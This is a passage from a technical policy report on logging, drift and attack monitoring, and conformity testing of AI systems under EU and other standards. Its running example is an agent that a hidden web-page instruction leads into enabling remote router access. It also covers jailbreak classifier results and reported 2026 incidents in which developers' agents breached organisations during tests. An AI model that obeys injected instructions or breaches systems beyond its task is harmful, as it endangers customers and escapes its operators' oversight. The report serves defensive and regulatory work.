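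Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to investigate a complaint made after three weeks, but if an attacker left remote access on and waited a year to use it, a log kept for only six months would be gone. The home-networking agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the company might have no logging duty under the Act.

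### Two draft standards on logging

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is the draft European standard meant to put Article 12 into practice. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, in May 2026, and CEN lists May 2027 as its publication date. Under the draft, providers must decide how much traceability the system's purpose calls for, then check each hazardous situation against a table of further requirements. If a harm is irreversible, for example, they must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take much longer than six months, and providers have to guess in advance how long people will take to notice the harm.

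For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An investigator could verify both for the router agent, which was running the right version and is supposed to change router settings, without learning why it turned on remote access.

CEN's examples of events are mostly from industrial equipment and computer operations, such as a change in temperature, a device switching off or a change in processor use. The draft groups events by the purpose of logging them, according to the table of contents in its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls do not appear in the headings, so developers of agents will probably have to use their own risk assessment to decide which of these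 events to log. The definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen, which is useful for agents because it would cover a missing approval like the one in the sample record.

prEN 18229-1 relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the law. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished.

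An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to a vote that ended in February 2026. It makes risk the basis for deciding which events to detect and which of those to log. Where applicable, the technical documentation must justify these choices, explain the precision of timestamps and any limits on storage, and specify how the system reacts if the log runs out of memory. An assessor can check all of this by reading the documentation. But the draft only recommends timestamping each entry, and requires links between related entries only where they are relevant, technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. ISO/IEC also acknowledge in the introduction that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use.

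According to VDE's summary, the clause on what to log concentrates on errors: error codes, their severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The router incident involved no software error, since every tool did what the agent requested. However, the draft also lists user requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, so the incident would leave some entries. Possible attacks also trigger logging, but only if something in the system recognises them.

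EN 304 223 applies to the home-networking company if it claims conformity, whether or not its agent is high-risk. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires logging of "system and user actions", which, read literally, covers the agent's tool calls and the customer's request. The text of a web page is neither a system action nor a user action, so an operator could log that the agent opened the page, discard the contents and claim to comply. An assessor could object that the provision is meant to support investigations and that such a log doesn't. ETSI doesn't specify log fields or a retention period that would settle the disagreement. A separate provision recommends, but doesn't require, that developers log changes to system prompts.

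### OpenTelemetry's common format

Engineers have meanwhile been working on a shared format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how programs record their operations, so that companies can collect the data with any compatible tool. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and an identifier. Spans that belong to the same request share a trace identifier, and each one includes the identifier of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for model calls, document searches and tool use.

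| Information | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required if available |
| Random seed | `gen_ai.request.seed` | Required if the request includes one |
| System prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| Input and earlier messages | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
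| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in |
| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |

"Opt-in" means the software records the field only if someone switches it on. A company that kept the defaults would know that its agent had read a page and changed two settings, but not what the page contained or which settings changed. OpenTelemetry has good reasons for this default, since prompts and outputs are often long and sensitive, and many people can usually read operational logs. For production systems where size or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content in a separate, better-protected place and putting only a reference in the span, as the sample record does with the web page. It has not yet defined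 a common format for those references.

Some evidence may be missing even with every option turned on. The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so it has the same weakness as a training record that contains a web address but no hash. The fields for models contain names, not hashes. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list includes fields for an agent's identifier and version but none for identifying the user, so companies have to use the project's general-purpose fields or their own.

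The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry marks all the fields for generative AI as "Development", its label for parts that are not yet stable. It has renamed the provider and token-count fields and removed the original prompt field. Existing software is supposed to keep using the old names by default, so an investigator may need to search for both old and new names. In 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which still had no official release on 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). A standards committee could recommend the format now, but if it made particular field names mandatory, it might soon have to revise them.

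### Records split between companies

The home-networking company runs its own model, but many companies rent one. A company that deploys a rented model knows the customer, the request and the tool calls. The model's provider knows which weights produced the answer and whether a filter intervened, and a cloud host may have the only record of the hardware and software that ran the model. NIST's report on monitoring also describes fragmented logging as a problem. The deployer may not know whose model produced the answer, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name in a span, the record of a single operation, may be wrong for this reason.

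The usual remedy is a shared trace identifier. Under the W3C's Trace Context standard, the deployer's software attaches a random 128-bit number to its request, and every service that handles the request copies the number into its log. Investigators can then match the entries without relying on clocks. Otherwise, if one company's clock is five seconds fast, the agent may appear to have changed the setting before it read the page.

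A shared identifier doesn't give anyone access to the other companies' logs. The W3C standard also lets a service replace the identifier at the edge of its network, and the model provider may delete its entries after a month. The AI Act does little to help, because Article 19 binds the provider of the high-risk system, not a company that only supplied the general-purpose model inside it. A deployer therefore needs a contract that sets out which fields the model provider keeps, how long it keeps them and who may see them. Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get one.

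### Personal data and storage

Customers tell a support agent their names and addresses, and some will paste in a password. Companies can run software that redacts such details before storing a prompt, but it will miss some and can also destroy evidence. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent e-mail a customer's files to an attacker. If the software replaces every e-mail address with "redacted", the log no longer shows where the files went.

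A better method is to replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so investigators can see that forty customers' files went to one destination, and someone with the key can test whether it matches a suspect's address. But the codes are still personal data, because anyone with the key can also test innocent customers' addresses.

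The cost of storage depends heavily on whether a company's logs repeat text they already contain. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. In a conversation with 20 calls to the model, each adding 2,000 tokens, a log that stores every complete input contains 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, while a log that stores each new piece once contains 40,000. At about four bytes per token and 100,000 conversations a day, six months of logs take up roughly 30 terabytes with the first method and 3 with the second. Three terabytes fit on one disk, so cost is a weak reason for not keeping text, although screenshots and video need far more space.

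Some companies save space by keeping only a random sample of traces. This works for measuring average speed, but a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing the one conversation in which an attack succeeded. ISO/IEC suggest logging more often during a cyberattack, which helps only after somebody has noticed the attack. When content is stored separately from traces, OpenTelemetry advises that software offer every conversation for upload, whether or not its trace is in the sample.

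### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The company that controls a log may also have the most to lose from it. After a serious incident, the company could delete the entry showing that its system prompt caused it. An attacker who has taken over the server could also delete entries, as could an agent with access to the log files.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each entry eᵢ, the logging software computes

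hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the previous hash to the new entry. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it. Someone who controls the whole log could simply recompute them, so the company also has to send the latest hash to an outside body at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour.

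To check one entry in a simple chain, an auditor needs all the later entries, or at least their hashes. This isn't necessary if the entries are hashed in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single value. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes are then enough to prove that an entry belongs to the log, without disclosing any other entry.

Deleting personal data would break a chain built directly on the text. The company can hash each entry's text together with a random value, build the chain on those hashes, and keep the text and random values elsewhere. If a customer asks for deletion, the company erases both the text and its random value. The chain can still be verified, but investigators can see only that an entry existed.

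None of this stops a company from writing false entries or leaving entries out. Numbering the entries exposes a missing one only if the software had already given it a number. A separate gateway that all tool calls have to pass through is harder for the agent to bypass, and ISO/IEC allow logging components outside the AI system. But the gateway records only what passes through it, and if the company runs the gateway, outsiders still have to trust the company.

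### Replaying the event

The complete sample record shows that the hidden instruction was in the model's input when it acted, which is strong circumstantial evidence of the cause but not proof. A more direct test is to run the model again on the logged input, once with the instruction and once without. The test has to use the stored page and the logged tool results, because the live page has changed and live tool calls could open another customer's router.

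One replay may not reproduce the event. OpenTelemetry describes a seed only as making the same result more likely, and rounding differences between machines can change an answer even when the seed and the weights are the same. The investigator therefore has to repeat the test and count how often the event occurs. If the instruction works 2% of the time, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Suppose it works in three of 150 runs, and remote access stays off in another 150 runs without the instruction. If the instruction made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that all three cases fell in the runs with the instruction. If there were 500 runs of each kind and ten cases, all in the runs with the instruction, that chance would drop to about 0.1%.

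All these runs need the same model. A provider may update a rented model without changing its name, so a deployer should request a specific dated version (called pinning) and log the name of the version that produced the response. Pinning doesn't necessarily freeze the provider's filters or the software that runs the model, and providers retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two. The home-networking company can avoid losing a version by keeping its weights for as long as it keeps the logs. A company that rents its model can't, so it should run the replays before the provider withdraws the version.

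## Detecting attacks and failures in operation

The log of the router incident was complete, but nobody looked at it until the customer complained three weeks later. To find out sooner, the home-networking company needs software that monitors the agent's traffic and raises an alert. Drift tests compare recent traffic with older traffic. Other detectors check whether a single input is unlike anything in the training data. Screening classifiers detect particular kinds of attack or forbidden output.

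### Tests for drift

A drift test compares a reference window, from a period when the system worked well, with a live window, such as the past week. One common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. An analyst sorts the data in both windows into the same categories and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of category i in the reference window and qᵢ its share in the live one. A category adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share has gone up or down.

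| Type of request | Reference window | Live window | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connection | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Lost password | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| New device | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is serious, so this change is moderate. These thresholds don't depend on the number of requests in each window, but with ten categories and only 100 requests per window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. A significance test accounts for sample size, but with millions of requests it will detect differences too small to matter.

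The company also has to sort free text into categories before it can run the test, and the test detects only changes in the size of those categories. If attackers send requests that look like complaints about slow connections, the category sizes will barely change.

Drift doesn't always mean harm. The shift in the example could come from a popular new router that went on sale last week, and the agent may answer questions about it well. Harm can also occur without any change in the inputs. If the manufacturer moves a setting to a different menu, customers may ask the same questions as before, but the agent's old answers will be wrong. This is drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and a test of inputs alone can't detect it. A hidden instruction on one web page may affect one conversation in 100,000, which is too few to change an average noticeably. And if the agent has given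 bad advice since its launch, the reference window contains the bad advice too, so a comparison with it may show no change.

Measuring accuracy directly would be better, but it requires correct answers to compare with. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later, and if it blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. When a customer stops writing to the router agent, the company can't tell whether the problem is solved or the customer has given up. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, lists the lack of reliable reference answers among the barriers to monitoring and cites research that describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

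The company can pay people to check a sample of answers. This works well for large failures. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, checking about 140 answers from each window gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a fall from 95% to 94%, the company would have to check about 8,000 from each.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers call an input "out of distribution" if it comes from a different source or population than the training data, such as a holiday photo sent to an X-ray classifier. Most detectors reuse the classifier. Some measure how far the input's features (the numbers the network computes just before its answer) are from those of the training examples. Others reject an input if the classifier gives no class a high probability.

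*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the classifier may confidently call it a dog. But a blurred picture of a cat may get a low confidence score even though the classifier has seen thousands of cats.

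In one demonstration, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance reached an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

They also tested whether a better measure of distance would help. They built an "oracle" for four networks trained on ImageNet and gave it examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. On the hardest datasets even the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly, so the features lacked the necessary information. Choosing the most useful features in advance raised the AUC of the distance method by more than ten percentage points on average. But features that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and a company can't know in advance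 which kind it will encounter. Larger models and more training data didn't remove the problem.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect this. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the best result its type of model allows as the data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The training data is the same whichever unfamiliar inputs arrive later, so the algorithm must use one rule for all of them, and a rule that suits one case can be bad for another.

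Even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is probably of little practical use. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images whose subject and style both differ clearly from the training data. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

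In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that these results are too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They turn several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learnability that doesn't require a single guarantee to cover every case. Even so, a company may not know whether it has collected enough data for its own case.

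A detector of this kind can therefore be useful against accidents, such as a broken camera or a document in the wrong format. Attackers are harder to detect because they can choose inputs that the detector accepts. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good detector of adversarial examples would contain a good classifier. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. An attacker now changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. The detector can be used to classify x̂ as follows:

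1. If the detector accepts x̂, use its label, which must be correct.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is among them.
3. Use the label of the accepted image. That image is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct too.

The search makes this classifier far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. A detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, while the best known classifiers at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The 12 results could still be right, since a slow method might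 achieve what no fast one can, but other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

### Classifiers that screen traffic

If a company knows what it wants to stop, it can train a classifier on examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from the list, and the team varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. One of the resulting classifiers checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score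 passes a threshold.

The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, which used jailbreaks that the developers had kept out of the training data. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Human participants attacked an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the evidence from human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, and no jailbreak got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One apparent success came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone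 would have missed this mistake. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report none, so it presumably came from later testing.

The first system judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had a single classifier read both together. This took 50% more computation than the old design, so they reduced the computation by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

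| System | Computation added, relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The clearest improvement is in the extra computation needed, which fell to about 1% of the model's own. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed only 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

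The evidence for better security is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system's rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of the two-stage version without a probe, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, but Cunningham and colleagues give 0.073% for the first design in their own comparison. From that baseline, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so it is best read as an upper limit on false refusals.

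These classifiers cover weapons, so they would not have stopped the instruction to switch on remote access to a router. A company can train a classifier for prompt injection in a similar way, but the adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time.

Some developers also screen the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Rao and colleagues cite promising early results from this method, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

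### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose the router agent receives one million requests, of which ten are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts and about ten correct ones.

| | Requests | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
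| Attacks | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Harmless requests | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

About one alert in a hundred is real. In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, s the share of attacks detected and f the share of harmless requests flagged, the share of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alert. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, it would need to test about 300,000 harmless requests, even if none of them caused a false alarm. A sample of 5,000 conversations, like the one for Anthropic's first classifiers, is much too small.

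The harm from false alerts depends on what the company does with them. If the software refuses flagged requests, a thousand customers have to rephrase a question. If a person has to spend five minutes investigating each alert, the work takes 84 hours. If a million requests arrive every day, the company needs more than ten full-time reviewers, who will find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 and may stop reading carefully.

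Grouping alerts by customer can help. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 customers with ten requests each, and one customer makes all ten attacks. If false alarms occur at random, only four or five innocent customers will have two or more alerts, while the attacker almost certainly will. Staff would then have about six accounts to investigate instead of a thousand alerts. In practice, false alarms are not random, because a network engineer who often asks about remote access will trigger the same detector repeatedly. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts.

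### Delays in the incidents of 2026

Operators take time to notice an attack and more time to tell the people affected. In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

In another case, the victim noticed the attack first. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

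These cases are too few to establish a typical detection delay, and they include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. But the Hugging Face attack and the breaches at Anthropic happened in the developers' own tests, where the companies controlled the agents and could record everything the agents did. A small company using a rented model is unlikely to detect an incident sooner.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

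AI 800-4, published in March 2026, shows that the subject is still unsettled. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 to find out what makes monitoring difficult. Two were small, with 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, although AI 800-4 gives a total of more than 250. They also reviewed 87 papers published by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme into six categories of monitoring.

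| Category | Question | Gaps and barriers specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift; missing reference answers; no agreed baselines |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines; costs other than computing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems affect each other; users ignore requests for feedback |
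| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service; complex and changing policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; harms spread thinly over many people; effects of openly released models |

The report's single entry for security is misleading on its own, because most problems with reporting attacks and vulnerabilities appear among the difficulties that affect every category. The first such difficulty is the lack of trusted guidelines. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and they lacked guidance on how to respond to an anomaly. Methods are also hard to transfer, because a measure that is useful for one product may be meaningless for another.

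Other difficulties are more organisational than statistical. The developer of a model often doesn't know how people use it unless the company that deployed it passes the information on, and legal reasons may prevent that company from sharing its logs. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and qualified staff are hard to find. New versions also arrive faster than people can review them.

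The report lists open questions under five headings:

- Purpose: how does monitoring relate to risk management and to audits?
- Responsibility: who monitors, and who has to fix what they find?
- Scope: should monitoring depend on the level of risk, and are existing metrics good enough?
- Cadence: how often should it happen, and what should trigger a new evaluation? One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"
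- Methods: which tests from before release still work afterwards, and how should automated checks and human review be combined?

The report catalogues experts' opinions and published concerns. Rao and colleagues count how often each category came up, but they don't measure how common or serious the problems are. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller one. The report suggests that researchers may have neglected human factors, although the difference could also reflect who attended. It doesn't recommend a drift statistic, a false-alarm rate or a time limit for detection. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, invited comments while the institute considered how best to support this work.

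### The monitoring provisions of EN 304 223

Three months earlier, ETSI had settled on cautious wording in EN 304 223, which requires logging but only recommends analysing the logs (5.4.2-2) and tracking performance (5.4.2-4). It also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help against security threats (5.4.2-3). Anthropic's probe is an example of such monitoring, but a company that rents a model usually has no access to its activations.

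The standard is stricter about responding to an attack than about detecting one. Provision 5.2.2-5 requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan. A company can therefore comply if it has a well-rehearsed plan but no reliable way to detect incidents. An assessor might object that such a plan is incomplete, but the provision doesn't specify what it must contain.

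Requiring operators to test their monitoring would be more useful than changing "should" to "shall" in ETSI's monitoring provisions. An operator could comply with the reworded provisions by computing a PSI once a month and filing the result. To test its monitoring, the operator could plant harmless imitation attacks in its live traffic, without telling the staff who handle alerts, and record how many the staff found, how long it took and how many false alerts they had to read. If the staff found all of 60 planted attacks, the operator could rule out, at 95% confidence, a detection rate below about 95% for attacks of that kind.

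## How conformity is judged when methods are immature and systems change

Suppose an operator plants 60 simulated attacks in its own traffic and its staff find 54 of them. An assessor learns something about the operator's monitoring, but someone still has to set a pass mark and decide whether the result remains valid after the next model update. These decisions are harder for AI than for a cipher because both the test methods and the systems keep changing.

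### From a test result to a verdict

An assessor needs a threshold and a decision rule to turn a result into a pass or a fail. The decision rule determines how to treat the uncertainty in a sample. Suppose a standard allows prompt injection to succeed in at most 1% of attempts, and a laboratory makes 300 attempts. A lenient rule would pass the system if no more than three succeed. A strict rule would pass it only if the results rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, which requires all 300 attempts to fail.

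| Rule | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 of 300 attempts succeed | 93% | 15% |
| None of 300 attempts succeeds | 22% | 0.2% |

The lenient rule passes about one in seven systems that are twice as vulnerable as the standard allows, while the strict rule fails most systems that are well within the standard. Both errors become very rare with 3,000 attempts and a maximum of 30 successes, so a committee that sets a threshold should also set the sample size.

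It should also limit retries. Under the lenient rule, a developer whose system has a true rate of 2% would have a 55% chance of passing at least once in five tests with fresh attacks. If the developer only has to report the successful test, the assessor won't know about the others.

In the EU, the experts who could set such numbers sit on a private committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC run jointly. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it checks finished standards against the law and can refuse to cite them. But if a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law, the Commission cannot interfere with its technical content. It relies on its own officials and the JRC for these reviews, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act.

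The inquiry began when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission said it did not hold them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in November 2026. The affiliations matter because a threshold for "appropriate" security is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

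### What prEN 18282 promises

The draft European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria to enable decisions" on whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If it does provide such criteria, it will fill much of the gap in EN 304 223.

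The free sample of the draft contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, but none of the requirements in clauses 5 to 12. Committee members can't disclose the rest because ongoing projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Readers of the sample therefore can't tell which provisions use "shall", which attacks a provider has to try, or whether the clause on acceptance criteria contains any numbers.

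The table of contents shows that Clause 10 covers measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of them. Clause 11 covers testing, and its part on adversarial testing has headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The committee has evidently recognised that a test needs a threat model, which ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks lacks.

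Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is very short. In the German edition, it shares page 40 with the clause on red-team testing and the first three parts of clause 12. A table of thresholds for different attacks and products would not fit there. The clause more likely has providers set and justify their own criteria, although only the full text could confirm this. The clause on threats to generative AI also fills less than a page, even though the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

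The draft has no normative references, which are other documents a user must follow to comply. It therefore can't require a provider to use a test method from another standard, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so any binding method has to be in the few pages of clause 11.

If specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", the standard's introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for a company that rents a language model. Without access to the weights, it can't run attacks that use gradients, but it can have people and programs attack the system through prompts.

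The same principle could excuse a provider that finds a week of expert testing too expensive. The introduction doesn't explain whether cost makes a technique unattainable, or how good the alternative has to be. An assessor would then judge the quality of an argument instead of a test result. The principle's status is also unclear, because the ISO/IEC drafting rules don't allow requirements in an introduction. An exception found only there may not override a "shall" in the main text.

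### Assessing conformity with EN 304 223

ETSI instead put the assessment of EN 304 223 into a separate specification, TS 104 216. An older pair of ETSI documents shows how such a division can work. EN 303 645 sets security requirements for connected household devices, and TS 103 701 explains how to test them. The manufacturer first declares which provisions the device meets and describes how. The laboratory then uses conceptual tests to check whether the described design would satisfy a provision, and functional tests to check whether the device matches the description. The verdict for each test is pass, fail or inconclusive.

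This works well for the ban on universal default passwords. The laboratory reads how the manufacturer generates passwords, then checks some devices. The same procedure would be weaker for provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223, which requires systems to be designed to withstand adversarial attacks. The home-networking company might write that it screens web pages with a classifier. A laboratory could confirm that the classifier exists and runs on every page, and the company would pass even if an adaptive attack got through most of the time.

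A testing specification could close this gap by naming attacks and setting a maximum success rate for them. But EN 304 223 cites the testing specification, TS 104 216, only for information, so a developer that failed the test could reply that the standard contains no such limit. ETSI would have to put the limit in the standard or make TS 104 216 a binding reference.

### Accuracy and robustness in the European standards

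The European committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, as listed in an earlier sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the committee had given that number to transparency. Accuracy is now part 4 of the series and robustness is part 5. CEN's summary of part 4 describes terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Germany's standards institute lists 4 August 2026 as the start of its project on part 5.

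A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is meant to help companies with robustness until the harmonised standards are available. It isn't binding, and its reference to prEN 18229-2 is out of date because the draft with that number is now about transparency.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a standard for all sectors can't be specific enough about robustness. A committee first has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which disturbances, and both depend on the use, the data and the model. The disturbances might be fog and stickers for a traffic-sign classifier, or different CV formats for a hiring tool. The paper notes that the Commission's request asked for at least a range of technical options, which the planned standards don't yet offer. It proposes several layers of standards, with general rules at the top and specific tests below. A committee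 could then set a numerical requirement for traffic-sign classifiers without setting one for every AI system, but the lower layers would take years to write.

The law's terms also cause difficulty because they differ from those of machine-learning research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the two. In the Act, robustness mostly concerns errors and faults, while resistance to deliberate attacks comes under cybersecurity. Researchers call that resistance "adversarial robustness". An engineer who looks for adversarial examples in the future robustness standard may therefore find that the committee has left them to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

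### China's fixed numbers

China has been much more willing to set numerical thresholds. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but companies must register many public AI services with the authorities, who assess the services' security. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. That document sets the following minimums for a provider's assessment.

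| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
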